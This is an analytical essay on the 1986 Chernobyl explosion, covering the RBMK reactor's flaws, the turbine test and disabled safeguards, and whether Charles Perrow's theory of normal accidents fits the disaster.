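# Chernobyl as a normal accident and as a lesson for AI

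## What happened in the 1986 turbine test, and which safeguards were off?

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, during a test of its emergency power supply. Soviet officials first blamed the crew, who had run the test with several protections switched off. Later investigators shifted much of the blame to the reactor. The sociologist Charles Perrow had already described another kind of failure, which he called a "normal accident", in which several faults, often small, interact in ways nobody anticipated. Such accidents are rare, but the system's structure makes them inevitable. Any lesson from Chernobyl depends on which description fits, and that depends on what the operators did that night and what they could have known.

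The argument centers on two reports by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). INSAG-1, *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), is based on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna four months after the explosion. In INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the group corrected INSAG-1 point by point and reprinted two Soviet investigations from 1991. Nikolai Shteynberg led the commission behind the fuller investigation, which worked for the Soviet nuclear regulator and built its timeline from the plant's logs and computer records.

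### A reactor that was worst at low power

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which graphite slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, and ordinary water flowing through some 1,660 vertical tubes carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils, more neutrons remain to split uranium, the power rises, and more water boils.

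Engineers measure such pushes on the chain reaction in units of β, the small share of neutrons that emerge with a delay of seconds. Below one β, the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, so it changes slowly enough for machinery to control. Above one β, it can grow without them, and the power can multiply within fractions of a second. According to INSAG-7, turning all the water to steam would take away 2β in a reactor with fresh fuel, but add 4 to 5β with the partly spent fuel of normal running, which reactor 4 had. Low power increased the danger. At 200 megawatts of heat, about 6 percent of full power, the core held little steam and its water was within a few degrees of boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of new steam.

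Splitting uranium produces iodine, which decays into xenon-135, a strong absorber of neutrons. At steady high power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After reactor power drops, xenon builds up for hours, and operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reactor running.

The operating reactivity margin measures how much absorber is left in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of control rods. The crew needed the chief engineer's permission to keep the reactor running below 26 rods, and had to shut it down immediately at 15. They understood the margin as having enough rods to keep the power evenly spread through a core 12 metres wide and 7 metres high. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown might not work if the margin was too low. They also couldn't check it easily, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console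 and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

The margin mattered so much because of the rods' shape. Most of the 211 rods had a length of graphite below the absorber to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. The graphite was shorter than the core, so when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water stood in the channel beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so lowering the rod at first sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. This is called the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

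One rod doing this is harmless, but nearly all of them doing it together is not. Shteynberg's commission cited calculations, made after the accident, showing that a scram braked the reaction strongly when the margin was about 30 rods. With a margin of 15, it braked the reaction weakly, by less than one β over the first six seconds. With 7, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds, and the rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. Start-up tests had revealed the effect in 1983, but nobody had changed the rods or the operating rules.

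### The test

A nuclear plant that loses its outside electricity still has to pump water through the core, and its diesel generators need time to start. The designers meant to power the pumps in the meantime from the turbine, whose heavy rotor can keep generating electricity as it slows after the steam stops. Unit 4's safety design relied on this, but the unit went into service in December 1983 without a test of it. A 1982 trial on unit 3 had failed because the generator could not sustain the current for long enough. Engineers modified the equipment and tried again in 1984 and 1985. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the power still ran down too fast in 1985, and the 1986 test was meant to try new voltage regulators.

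Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance, and the test was to take place as its power was reduced. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the operators were to lower the reactor's output to between 700 and 1,000 megawatts of heat, isolate the emergency cooling so that it would not start by mistake, cut the steam to the turbine, and let the slowing generator drive four of the eight main pumps while the other four ran on outside power.

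The crew began lowering the power at 01:06 on 25 April. By early morning the reactor was at about half power, and at 07:10 the computer calculated the margin as 13.2 rods, below the level at which the rules required a shutdown. The operators carried on. They noted in the log that the computer was leaving twelve rods out of its count, so the true figure is uncertain. At 14:00 they isolated the emergency cooling. In the same hour the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test because the grid needed the electricity, and the unit stayed at half power until 23:10. The night shift was on duty by the time the unit reached the planned level at 00:05 on 26 April.

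The reactivity margin fell too low during the second power reduction, after midnight. INSAG-7 lists the earlier hours at half power among the sources of the later trouble, but the margin figures fit rather badly with blaming the xenon on that delay. The margin reached its low for 25 April in the morning, well before the grid controller's call, and had recovered to 26 rods by 23:10.

The crew kept reducing the power below 720 megawatts. At 00:28, at about 500 megawatts, the reactor operator switched from one set of automatic controls to another, and the power collapsed to 30. The advisory group attributed the collapse to operator error in INSAG-1, but wrote in INSAG-7 that there had been no operator error "as such". The commission wrote in one passage that the operator had been too slow to correct an imbalance in the controls, and in another that the cause was unknown.

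The operators pulled out more rods to restore power despite the growing xenon. By 01:03 they had steadied the reactor at about 200 megawatts, and Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, decided to run it there. At 01:03 and 01:07 they started the two standby pumps, as the test programme required, so that all eight were running. The extra flow left even less steam in the core, which lowered the reactivity, so still more rods had to come out. At 01:22:30 the plant's computer stored its readings on tape. Specialists at another plant used that tape to work out the margin only after the accident, and found that it had been about eight rods.

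At 01:23:04 the crew shut off steam to the turbine. Over the next 36 seconds, the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent and the automatic controls compensated. The commission found no reading from this period that required anyone to intervene. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the control rods started moving down.

Three seconds later the alarms for excessive power went off. Fuel broke apart, steam burst the tubes around it, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne plate covering the core. The designers had built the core space to survive the rupture of two tubes. The control rods jammed about halfway in. The operating log's entry for 01:24 begins "Severe shocks".

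### Which protections were off

Most of the automatic trips that the crew is usually said to have disabled would have triggered an emergency shutdown by inserting the control rods. The commission believed that nobody could have used the emergency shutdown after about 00:30 without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If it was right, leaving those trips on would not have prevented damage after that time.

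| Safeguard | Purpose | Did the rules allow the crew's action? | INSAG-1 | INSAG-7 | Would it have prevented the explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling, isolated from 14:00 | Floods the core after a pipe break | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval; the commission disagreed | A violation | Permitted, but a sign of poor safety culture | No |
| Trip on loss of both turbines, blocked at 00:43 | Shuts the reactor down when the second turbine stops | Yes; at low power the rules required it | "This trip would have saved the reactor" | That claim no longer seems valid | Probably not |
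| Trip on low water in the steam drums, left at its lower setting | Shuts the reactor down when the level falls | No | Disabled | Not disabled; the lower setting still worked | No, in the group's view |
| Trip on low steam pressure, reset at 00:36 | Stops the turbine, not the reactor | Yes | Soviet experts had called it a reactor protection | Repeats the commission's view that the crew were not to blame | No |
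| Minimum margin of 15 rods | A written limit with no automatic trip | No | A violation | A violation, and graver than the group had realised | Quite possibly |
| Minimum power of 700 megawatts | None before the accident | Yes; no such rule existed | Forbidden to run below it | Not forbidden, though it should have been | Perhaps |

Engineers had isolated the emergency cooling system, which replaces lost water, as they had for the 1984 and 1985 tests. No signal to start it occurred that night. The procedures conflicted on whether isolating it was allowed. One set let the chief engineer switch off its automatic start, while another required the system to be ready whenever the circuit was hot. The advisory group did not find the crew in violation, but it objected that the reactor had run for eleven hours at half power, which the test plan did not include, with a vital safety system out of service.

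INSAG-1 put the most emphasis on the blocked turbine trip. One turbine had been off since the afternoon. At 00:41 the crew disconnected the other from the grid to measure its vibrations, which was not in the test programme. With both turbines disconnected, the trip would have stopped the reactor, which is one explanation for why the crew blocked it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they blocked it so that they could repeat the test. If the trip had been active, it would have dropped the control rods at 01:23:04, when the core was in much the same state as it was 36 seconds later. The advisory group thought that this might well have destroyed the reactor. According to the magazine, blocking the trip probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds.

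The role of the water-level trip is less clear than it appears in either report. The trip had two settings, 600 and 1,100 millimetres below normal, and the crew should have switched to the stricter 600 setting as the power fell. The level first dropped past 600 at 00:34, so a correctly set trip would have triggered a shutdown about fifty minutes before the explosion. This would have ended the test, but it might also have set off the accident early if the commission was right about the state of the rods by then. Nobody seems to have calculated whether it would have.

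The crew did break an important rule by letting the reactivity margin fall below 15 rods' worth of absorber. With that much in the core, the shutdown would at least have reduced reactivity. Even so, the limit gave little protection. The commission described an ordinary sequence in which a reactor at full load, with an approved margin of 26 rods, automatically reduces its power and within about an hour has a margin of fewer than 15. Any shutdown after that could have repeated the events of 26 April even if nobody had made a mistake.

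The crew did not disable the trips that guard against high power and a fast rise in power. These fired at 01:23:43, when the control rods were already moving.

### Haste in the control room

Good evidence supports some of the familiar story of haste. The test ran more than nine hours late, in the middle of the night. When the staff could not bring the power back to the planned level, they changed the test on the spot, although they knew the plant was in a very different condition from the one intended. INSAG-7 calls this reprehensible, the same word it uses for the long failure to correct the known fault in the rods. The commission wrote of a "long standing habit" of reaching the set goal no matter what, and of a system of bonuses and penalties that favoured output over safety. This is evidence of general production pressure, but the commission cited no order or threat from that night.

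The test plan was also weak. The planners treated the test as an electrical experiment, although it changed the power supply to the main pumps and interfered with the protection system. The commission found the plan's safety measures inadequate and thought that the reactor's designers and the regulator should have had to approve it, but noted that national regulations did not require this. It blamed the plan less than the planners' ignorance of how an RBMK would behave under those conditions.

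There is less evidence that the night shift was unprepared. The delay certainly moved the test into its hours, but neither INSAG-7 nor the Soviet reports attached to it describe the handover or what the evening crew told the night crew. The advisory group did write that RBMK operators had little or no experience of controlling a reactor at low power with xenon spread unevenly through it, but that would have been true of the day shift as well. Psychologists who studied the plant's staff found them typical of Soviet nuclear workers.

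The instrument records show no sign of an emergency before 01:23:40, when the engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the commission could not establish why he pressed it. The 2019 television series *Chernobyl* shows Dyatlov bullying frightened subordinates through the test until they press the button in panic. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, Dyatlov insisted that the engineer pressed it calmly, to shut the reactor down at the end of the work, and named two other witnesses who had said the same. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in saying so. Even if he was right, that doesn't tell us how he spoke to the operators an hour earlier, when they were trying to raise the power.

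### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov had written the test programme and was in the control room. He survived a very large dose of radiation and spent almost four years in prison. In his article, he attacks INSAG-7, which he thought still protected the designers. He obviously had a stake in the dispute, but the Soviet reports printed with INSAG-7 support him on several technical points.

The advisory group had written that the falling flow of water was at least part of the cause, and left open whether the pumps had failed. Dyatlov replied that the pumps worked until the power surged and that the automatic regulator had easily handled the small loss of flow. The commission, reading the instruments, agreed with him. He also denied that water was boiling at the bottom of the core before the surge, and the commission likewise found steam only in the upper part. He concluded that the experiment had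 no bearing on the accident, because the reactor would have exploded even if the crew had cancelled it at the last moment and shut the reactor down.

He was just as firm about the power level. He wrote that he had chosen 700 megawatts himself for an incidental reason. He expected to check some steam valves before the test, and that check needed the power. After the power collapsed, by his account, he settled for 200 megawatts because it was enough for the test and the regulations allowed it. The advisory group held that the operators went to 200 because they could not get any higher. No document forbade 200, but on either account it departed from the programme.

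His defence is weakest on the margin. He conceded that the staff had overlooked its fall to eight rods, but pointed out that they had no way to monitor it. By his calculation, the seven missing rods raised the reactivity that steam could add by 0.14 percent, against the 2.5 to 3 percent already built into the core. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that the crew had made the reactor unstable, but it leaves out the missing rods' effect on the shutdown system. By the commission's figures, somewhere between 15 and 7 rods that system went from weakly reducing reactivity to increasing it. The crew crossed this threshold without knowing it was there, though the designers were to blame for its existence.

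The exact trigger of the surge was still unsettled when INSAG-7 appeared. The advisory group called the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and declined to go further. Three Soviet computer models all showed the reaction shifting to the bottom of the core as the rods went in, but their estimates of the surge ranged from 3.5 to 80 times the starting power, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. Dyatlov thought this last discrepancy was imaginary, because the plant's clock recorded only whole seconds and the true interval could have been almost four. The institute that had designed the reactor argued from its own calculations that the rods alone could not have caused the surge and that there must also have been another fault, such as failing pumps or a leak. The commission answered that in four years nobody had published proof of any such event.

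It is still unclear whether the accident would have happened at the planned power level of 700 megawatts. The commission thought it might not have, but added that nobody had done the studies to check. Dyatlov replied that this reactor was dangerous at every power level, though more so at some than at others.

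## What did Perrow mean by a normal accident, and why did he exclude Chernobyl?

Perrow published his theory two years before the Chernobyl explosion, basing it on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where much of a reactor's core melted. He wrote a paper on the organizational side of that accident for the presidential commission that investigated it. As he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he had until then explained organizations mainly by who held power in them, but he quickly decided that this accident had more to do with how the plant's parts were connected. He set out the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and the 1999 edition added an afterword on the disasters of the years between.

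### Complexity and coupling

Perrow counts the equipment, design, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings as parts of a system, and any of them can fail. Designers therefore add alarms, backups and buffers, which deal with most failures. Occasionally, though, two or more failures combine in a way nobody had thought of, get past the safeguards, and leave the operators unable to work out what is happening.

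Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system allows such combinations. Perrow contrasted complex interactions with linear ones, which people expect or can at least see. A crane operator who sees the hook give way above a boiler knows what will happen next. Complex interactions are unfamiliar or unexpected, and people either can't see them or can't make sense of them in time. In one of Perrow's examples, a tanker on the Mississippi scraped a wreck that some charts had put in the wrong place. The wreck happened to gash the tanker where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a link between the tank and the engine room, and the oil could spread from one to the other only because they were close together.

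Proximity is one of eight signs of complexity that Perrow listed in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001). The others are shared components whose failure disables several things at once, interconnected subsystems, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, few possible substitutes, indirect information, and limited understanding of the process. Several of these describe an RBMK, in which steam and power affect each other and operators read the reactivity margin indirectly.

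Complexity in this sense is a matter of degree and has little to do with sophistication. Building fighter planes is hard but involves mostly linear steps, whereas Perrow counted universities as complex.

Tight coupling means there is little slack or time between steps. Perrow listed six features of tightly coupled systems. The process can't wait, its steps have a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Backups and substitutes exist only where designers provided them. In a loosely coupled system people can improvise, as when a university finds another teacher for a class.

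Perrow plotted systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes. Some of his placements were:

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, mining, research firms |

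Nuclear plants are in the corner where both properties are strongest. Only systems with both produce normal accidents. Engineers can understand why a dam fails, even if the failure can't be stopped. A university is full of surprises, but people there have time to deal with them. Perrow placed the systems by his own judgment, and his placements shifted a little. The book treats mining as somewhat more complex than linear, while the 2001 article lists it among the linear systems.

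Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the system's structure makes them inevitable, and he said explicitly that he was making no claim about frequency. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) explains how an accident can be both inevitable and rare. A plant with millions of parts has billions of ways for small faults to coincide. Each coincidence is extremely unlikely, but sooner or later one of them will happen. Downer therefore argues that the same normal accident will hardly ever happen twice, and that engineers learn little from it because they already knew about the individual faults, such as sticking valves.

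### Three Mile Island

Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

In Downer's account, moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped valves and cut the flow of cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open while its indicator light showed it as closed. (Downer mistakenly says the valve failed to open.) The light showed only what the automatic system had told the valve to do, and nothing in the control room showed the valve's true position.

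The operators cut back the high-pressure injection of water into the reactor, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse. The designers had not foreseen that pockets of steam could produce misleading readings, or that the zirconium in the core could react with water. More than half the core melted. Perrow thought the whole core might have melted and the containment might have failed if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not noticed what the people already there had missed. To keep coolant moving, the staff resorted to two pumps not designed for the job. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

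Perrow thought "operator error" was a poor explanation of such accidents, because only hindsight showed what the operators should have done. He also doubted that a different style of management would have solved the problem. Tight coupling requires central control and quick obedience to procedures, since there is no time for debate. But when a system is also complex, only the people nearest the trouble have much chance of understanding it, so they need the freedom to depart from the manual. Perrow found no good way for one organization to have both central control and that freedom.

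People were partly to blame for Three Mile Island. Perrow wrote that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. What alarmed him was the thought that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had.

### Accidents that someone could have prevented

Perrow's other class, the component failure accident, is far more common. In these accidents, one failure leads to others through links that people understand and could have guarded against. Since operators, procedures and designs all count as components, the class covers bad management as well as broken parts. One of Perrow's examples is the release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. The drug company Hoffmann-La Roche knew of the danger and, by his account, would not allow the process in Switzerland. When the chemical reactor exploded, its safety device protected the plant by venting the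 dioxin over the neighbouring community.

Perrow gave three reasons why preventable accidents still happen in systems that could kill thousands. The first is production pressure. The captain of the tanker Torrey Canyon took a passage through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because missing the tide would have delayed him five days. He went through at full speed, met fishing boats, turned too late and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow pointed out that the captain's haste had also made the system more complex and more tightly coupled, by bringing the ship closer to hazards and using up its slack.

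The second is that investigators often have an interest in the result. Owners need only train or replace operators who are at fault, whereas someone has to pay to overhaul a faulty design. Perrow's student Leo Tasca compared official reports on four ship collisions with the court cases that followed, and found that in every report the investigators had neglected or ignored the facts that made the shipowner liable. The first Soviet account of Chernobyl, which blamed the crew, looks like another example.

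Perrow called his third reason the "socialization of risk", meaning that the public bears consequences that the people taking the risk escape. He described a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by inspecting property. It hired more traders, cut its inspectors and took on riskier clients. The currency profits more than covered the extra claims, but other people suffered the extra fires and explosions.

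Perrow wrote that in the purest system accident "no one did anything seriously wrong", and he included designers and managers as well as operators. In 2012 he described a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system still fails.

This amounts to a second test. The first concerns how the failures interacted and whether anyone could have anticipated it, while the second concerns how people behaved. An accident can pass one and fail the other, because careless people can also run into an interaction that nobody could have foreseen. Three Mile Island arguably passes the first test and not quite the second, yet Perrow kept it as his model. Downer suggests treating the normal accident as an ideal type, which real accidents resemble to different degrees. On that reading, an accident can involve some bad conduct and still count as normal, depending on how serious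 the mistakes were and whether the accident would have happened without them.

### The verdict on Chernobyl

In the 1999 afterword Perrow reviewed Chernobyl alongside the gas leak at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In the 2001 article he concluded that "none of these were truly system accidents". He wrote that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in every case, and that all four disasters were "clearly avoidable".

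Perrow still held this view in 2012, when he wrote that neither Chernobyl nor the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan was a normal accident. He classed both as disasters that had been waiting to happen because of management failures. Complexity and coupling had "aided" them, he wrote, but had not caused them. At Fukushima, the utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. He did not specify the mistakes at Chernobyl in either the 2001 article or the 2012 essay, but the uncorrected control rods, the weak test plan and the breach of the margin limit are obvious candidates.

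Perrow's treatment of Challenger shows more clearly what he meant by a management failure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had attributed the decision to launch to a bureaucracy slowly getting used to warning signs. Perrow objected that engineers had argued loudly against the launch the night before, and managers had overruled them. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote. The same objection could apply to INSAG-7, which put much of the blame for Chernobyl on poor safety culture.

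Perrow did not classify accidents by their scale. Three Mile Island, his model of a normal accident, never became a catastrophe, while he excluded Bhopal, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his figures. He thought an accident needed further bad luck to become a catastrophe, such as wind blowing the wrong way and a crowd of people nearby with no warning. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal, but none of them was.

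Downer reports the same verdict on Chernobyl. Argel Calcines Pedreira (2021), in *Chernobyl como 'accidente postnormal'*, also denies that it was a normal accident, but mainly because of the reactor's military origins, official secrecy and continuing doubt about how it exploded.

### How the opposite impression arose

Some of the confusion may come from the book's publicity. In its description of the 1999 edition, Princeton University Press presents Perrow's argument that precautions add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident, and adds in brackets that at Chernobyl "tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown". This doesn't quite call Chernobyl a normal accident, but a reader could easily take it that way. The test is also a rather weak example of Perrow's argument, and the emergency shutdown would have been a better one.

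A review of the new edition in MIT Technology Review, *Normal Accidents* (2000), went further, saying that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez had "borne out perfectly" Perrow's warnings about complexity and tight coupling. Perrow excluded all four. An undated essay on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's university website, *Normal Accidents and Macro-Systems*, calls Chernobyl a normal accident just after attributing it to a poorly designed reactor and human error. More recently, the entry *Chernobyl* in the You On AI Field Guide, an online reference work, says Perrow treated the disaster as the "purest illustration" of how safety systems cause accidents. It lists his 1999 afterword as further reading.

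Perrow's chart classifies systems rather than individual accidents, so an accident at a nuclear plant need not be a normal accident, even though he put nuclear plants in the chart's worst corner. Similarly, someone with a rare hereditary heart condition can still die in a car crash. Even in a nuclear plant, most interactions are linear, and ordinary component failures are much more common than normal accidents. Calling Chernobyl a normal accident is an understandable mistake, because two years earlier Perrow had predicted a major nuclear disaster within a decade. He had also argued that backups and safety devices can themselves cause accidents, and the reactor exploded during a test of a backup.

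Complexity and coupling still make a preventable accident worse. Tight coupling spreads a failure quickly whatever caused it, and at Chernobyl it left the crew no time to recover once the power surged. Bad management also makes true system accidents more likely, because it produces more small failures that can combine.

### Close the plants or run them better?

Perrow thought that trying harder would never be enough for systems prone to normal accidents. If such a system could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, he wanted society to abandon it, shrink it drastically, or redesign it so that its parts interacted less and failures spread more slowly. He saw no engineering reason, for example, to keep pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a paper on safety engineering, calls the theory "unnecessarily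 pessimistic" about what people can do without such measures.

Preventable accidents call for more ordinary remedies, such as better training, competent management and making companies pay for the harm they cause. In his review *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Jason Collins observes that Perrow criticizes managers so much in the book that he must have thought better ones would help even in complex systems.

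In the same 2012 essay, Perrow repeated that society should abandon existing nuclear plants, and he presented Chernobyl and Fukushima alongside his 1984 prediction of a major nuclear disaster. The comparison is awkward because, by his own account, neither was the kind of accident his theory makes inevitable. A supporter of nuclear power could answer that if both disasters were avoidable, they are a reason to fix reactors and run plants properly rather than close them.

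Perrow's 2001 article suggests a possible reply. He expected nuclear and chemical accidents to increase, partly because "we neither try hard enough to prevent them" nor make the systems simpler. If nobody can count on organizations to prevent the preventable accidents, those accidents are also a reason to close the plants. Unlike the argument about structure, this one depends on how well people run nuclear plants, and Perrow allowed in the same article that people might in time find ways to make the plants highly reliable.

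## Does the later evidence support Perrow's verdict?

The later evidence mostly supports Perrow's verdict. He gave few details when he called Chernobyl avoidable, but the Soviet investigations of 1991 supplied many. Engineers had seen the reactor's worst faults years before the explosion and had proposed repairs. The same investigations contain the best evidence against him, which is that the people in the control room knew almost nothing about those faults.

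### Warnings before 1986

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK, at the Leningrad plant, and radioactive material escaped. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, which Shteynberg's commission found unconvincing. Experts appointed by the responsible ministry in 1976 had asked for better calculations of the effect of steam and for a faster shutdown system, requests that would make little sense if one defective tube were the only problem. Nobody installed a faster system until after Chernobyl. The Leningrad reactor had also been running with a margin well below 15 rods, and according to Calcines Pedreira the 15-rod minimum dates from that accident. The Chernobyl staff never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident.

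In 1980 the institute that designed the RBMK listed conditions that made the reactor harder to control. They included a low reactivity margin, a high flow of water, heavily used fuel, and low power, at which the reaction could concentrate in one part of the core. All four conditions were present on the night of the test.

The positive scram effect appeared in late 1983 during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's unit 4. That December the Kurchatov Institute, responsible for the reactor's physics, warned in a letter that a scram might add reactivity after the power had dropped by half. It expected closer analysis to reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the design institute told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150. It never imposed the limit, which would not have been enough anyway, because a reactor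 within it could still have had a margin of only three to five rods, according to the commission.

Some information about the problem reached the plants, but only as a planned restriction on rod positions, and nobody explained to the operators why it mattered.

### Two official accounts

Calcines Pedreira was an engineering student in Moscow in 1986 and had trained at Chernobyl a few months before the explosion. He recalls that his professors could not explain it. Soviet specialists had learned as an axiom that reactors do not explode.

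A few people quickly identified the reactor's part in the accident. On 1 May V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, told the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the control rods and the effect of steam had caused it, not the operators. Volkov then wrote to the country's leaders. By the end of May, experts at the power ministry had blamed both the rods and the crew's breach of the reactivity margin.

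Aleksandrov had been the RBMK's scientific director. In June he chaired two meetings of the government's nuclear science council, at which the council attributed the accident to staff errors alone. At about the same time, officials announced changes to the other RBMKs. They added fixed absorbers to the cores, doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods, and adjusted the control rods so that they could no longer rise fully out of the core. The commission pointed out that these repairs were hard to reconcile with blaming the accident entirely on the staff.

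The Soviet delegation presented the council's version in Vienna in August. Its spokesman, the chemist Valery Legasov, called the accident an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations, and the delegation did not reveal the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisory group found the account plausible and did not look for another. Some Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the surge from the Soviet data, so they searched for an additional mechanism and proposed the positive scram effect, which Soviet experts first acknowledged in 1987. According to Calcines Pedreira, Legasov later came to think the designers were more to blame than the operators and should also stand trial.

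INSAG-7 gave less weight to the operators' role in the accident and more to the reactor's. It also traced the accident to a poor safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations", but still called some of the operators' critical actions "most ill judged".

Calcines Pedreira thinks politics shaped both reports. In 1986 the designers were still influential enough to protect themselves, but by 1992 the Soviet Union was gone and it was easy to condemn its whole nuclear industry. This is probably partly true. But the most damaging findings in INSAG-7 came from Soviet investigators, who began work for a Soviet regulator in 1990, and those findings rest on letters and test results from before the accident.

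### Perrow's criteria

Perrow's theory requires several failures, and Chernobyl had them, though they were not routine ones like those at Three Mile Island. The reactor's response to steam and its faulty shutdown system were each a serious hazard alone. The commission cited calculations that a large break in the cooling circuit could have caused an equally bad accident from the same starting state, even without the effect of the rods. A disaster would therefore not have required a billion-to-one coincidence of failures.

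Chernobyl most clearly meets the criterion that operators could not understand what was happening. At low power they had to rely on detectors outside the core, all at its mid-height, which could not show how the reaction was spread between top and bottom. Controlling the reactor in that state could take up to a thousand manipulations an hour. Still, operators at Three Mile Island faced contradictory signals for hours, while the Chernobyl crew saw readings that looked normal during the test and had nothing to explain until the reactor was already out of control.

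The crew had no time to recover after that. They could have abandoned the test at any point in the hour after the power collapsed, but if the commission was right that the emergency shutdown had already become unsafe by about 00:30, they had much less time to recover than they seemed to have.

It is harder to decide whether anyone could have anticipated the interaction. The designers have a reasonable defence, because the danger came from a combination of xenon, nearly boiling water, raised rods and a core whose upper and lower halves were reacting almost independently. Calculating this takes a three-dimensional model, and Soviet engineers had none until shortly before the accident. The commission accepted that the designers had never worked out how large the positive scram effect could be and had not understood that it could end in disaster. INSAG-7 describes a widespread view that the conditions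 in which the effect mattered would never arise.

Even so, the Kurchatov Institute had described the essential steps in a 1983 letter: the power falls, the margin shrinks, and a scram then adds reactivity. The Institute did not predict an explosion, but it asked for a careful study of how the reactor would behave in these conditions, a redesign of the rods, and a temporary limit on how many rods could be fully raised. The engineers had found a specific gap in their knowledge and had still not filled it more than two years later.

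The accident clearly does not meet the last criterion, that nobody did anything seriously wrong. Soviet rules from 1974 required designers to list every departure from the safety regulations in a plant's safety report. The commission found no such list for unit 4, but it found that the design broke nine articles of those rules in ways that were relevant to the accident. The crew's breach of the margin was also serious, although they could not have known how serious.

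The classification therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. Chernobyl looks very much like a normal accident if we consider only what the operators knew, because the shutdown button did the opposite of what they had reason to expect. But the designers knew that this could happen. Perrow's definition favours counting their knowledge too, because he asked whether anyone had thought of the interaction and included designers among the people who might be at fault. There is also a practical reason to include the designers, since a company could otherwise turn any accident into a normal one by keeping its operators ignorant.

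### Other explanations

Perrow and the advisory group both treat Chernobyl as an organizational failure, but the group emphasised attitudes to safety, while Perrow prefers explanations based on power rather than culture. Much of the commission's evidence is about who had power over whom, which fits Perrow's view. Until 1984 the nuclear regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Plants needed the designers' consent for any crucial decision, yet the designers bore no responsibility for the result. The designers had also planned the emergency system around the needs of the grid, so that most alarms would lower the power gradually and keep the plant supplying electricity. Production pressure had therefore shaped the design years before anyone in Kiev asked for a delay.

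Test results had already shown the scram effect by 1984, so independent reviewers that year would have needed only to read them and insist on a repair. The advisory group wrote that an independent review "surely" would have exposed the design faults. The usual objection is that blame comes easily in hindsight, and that reviewers with the same computers might have shared the designers' confidence. That would be a good objection if the faults had come to light only in 1986.

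The psychologist James Reason offered a related explanation in *Human Error* (1990), which includes Chernobyl as a case. He distinguished the active errors of people at the controls from latent failures, which designers and managers leave in a system and which can lie dormant for years. The RBMK's control rods are a good example of a latent failure. In the 1965 draft, their absorbers were 7 metres long, enough to cover the full height of the core, and 68 rods were reserved for emergencies. By the final design, most absorbers were 5 metres long and unit 4 had 24 emergency rods. Reason also wrote about safety devices that cause accidents. Calcines Pedreira applies this idea to the shutdown button, which operators trusted to stop the reactor in any circumstances.

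Latent failures explain how the crew came to be operating a reactor that was already dangerous. They don't determine which of Perrow's classes the accident belongs to, because normal accidents also have latent failures, such as the closed backup valves at Three Mile Island. Chernobyl differs from Three Mile Island because somebody had already found the fault and reported it.

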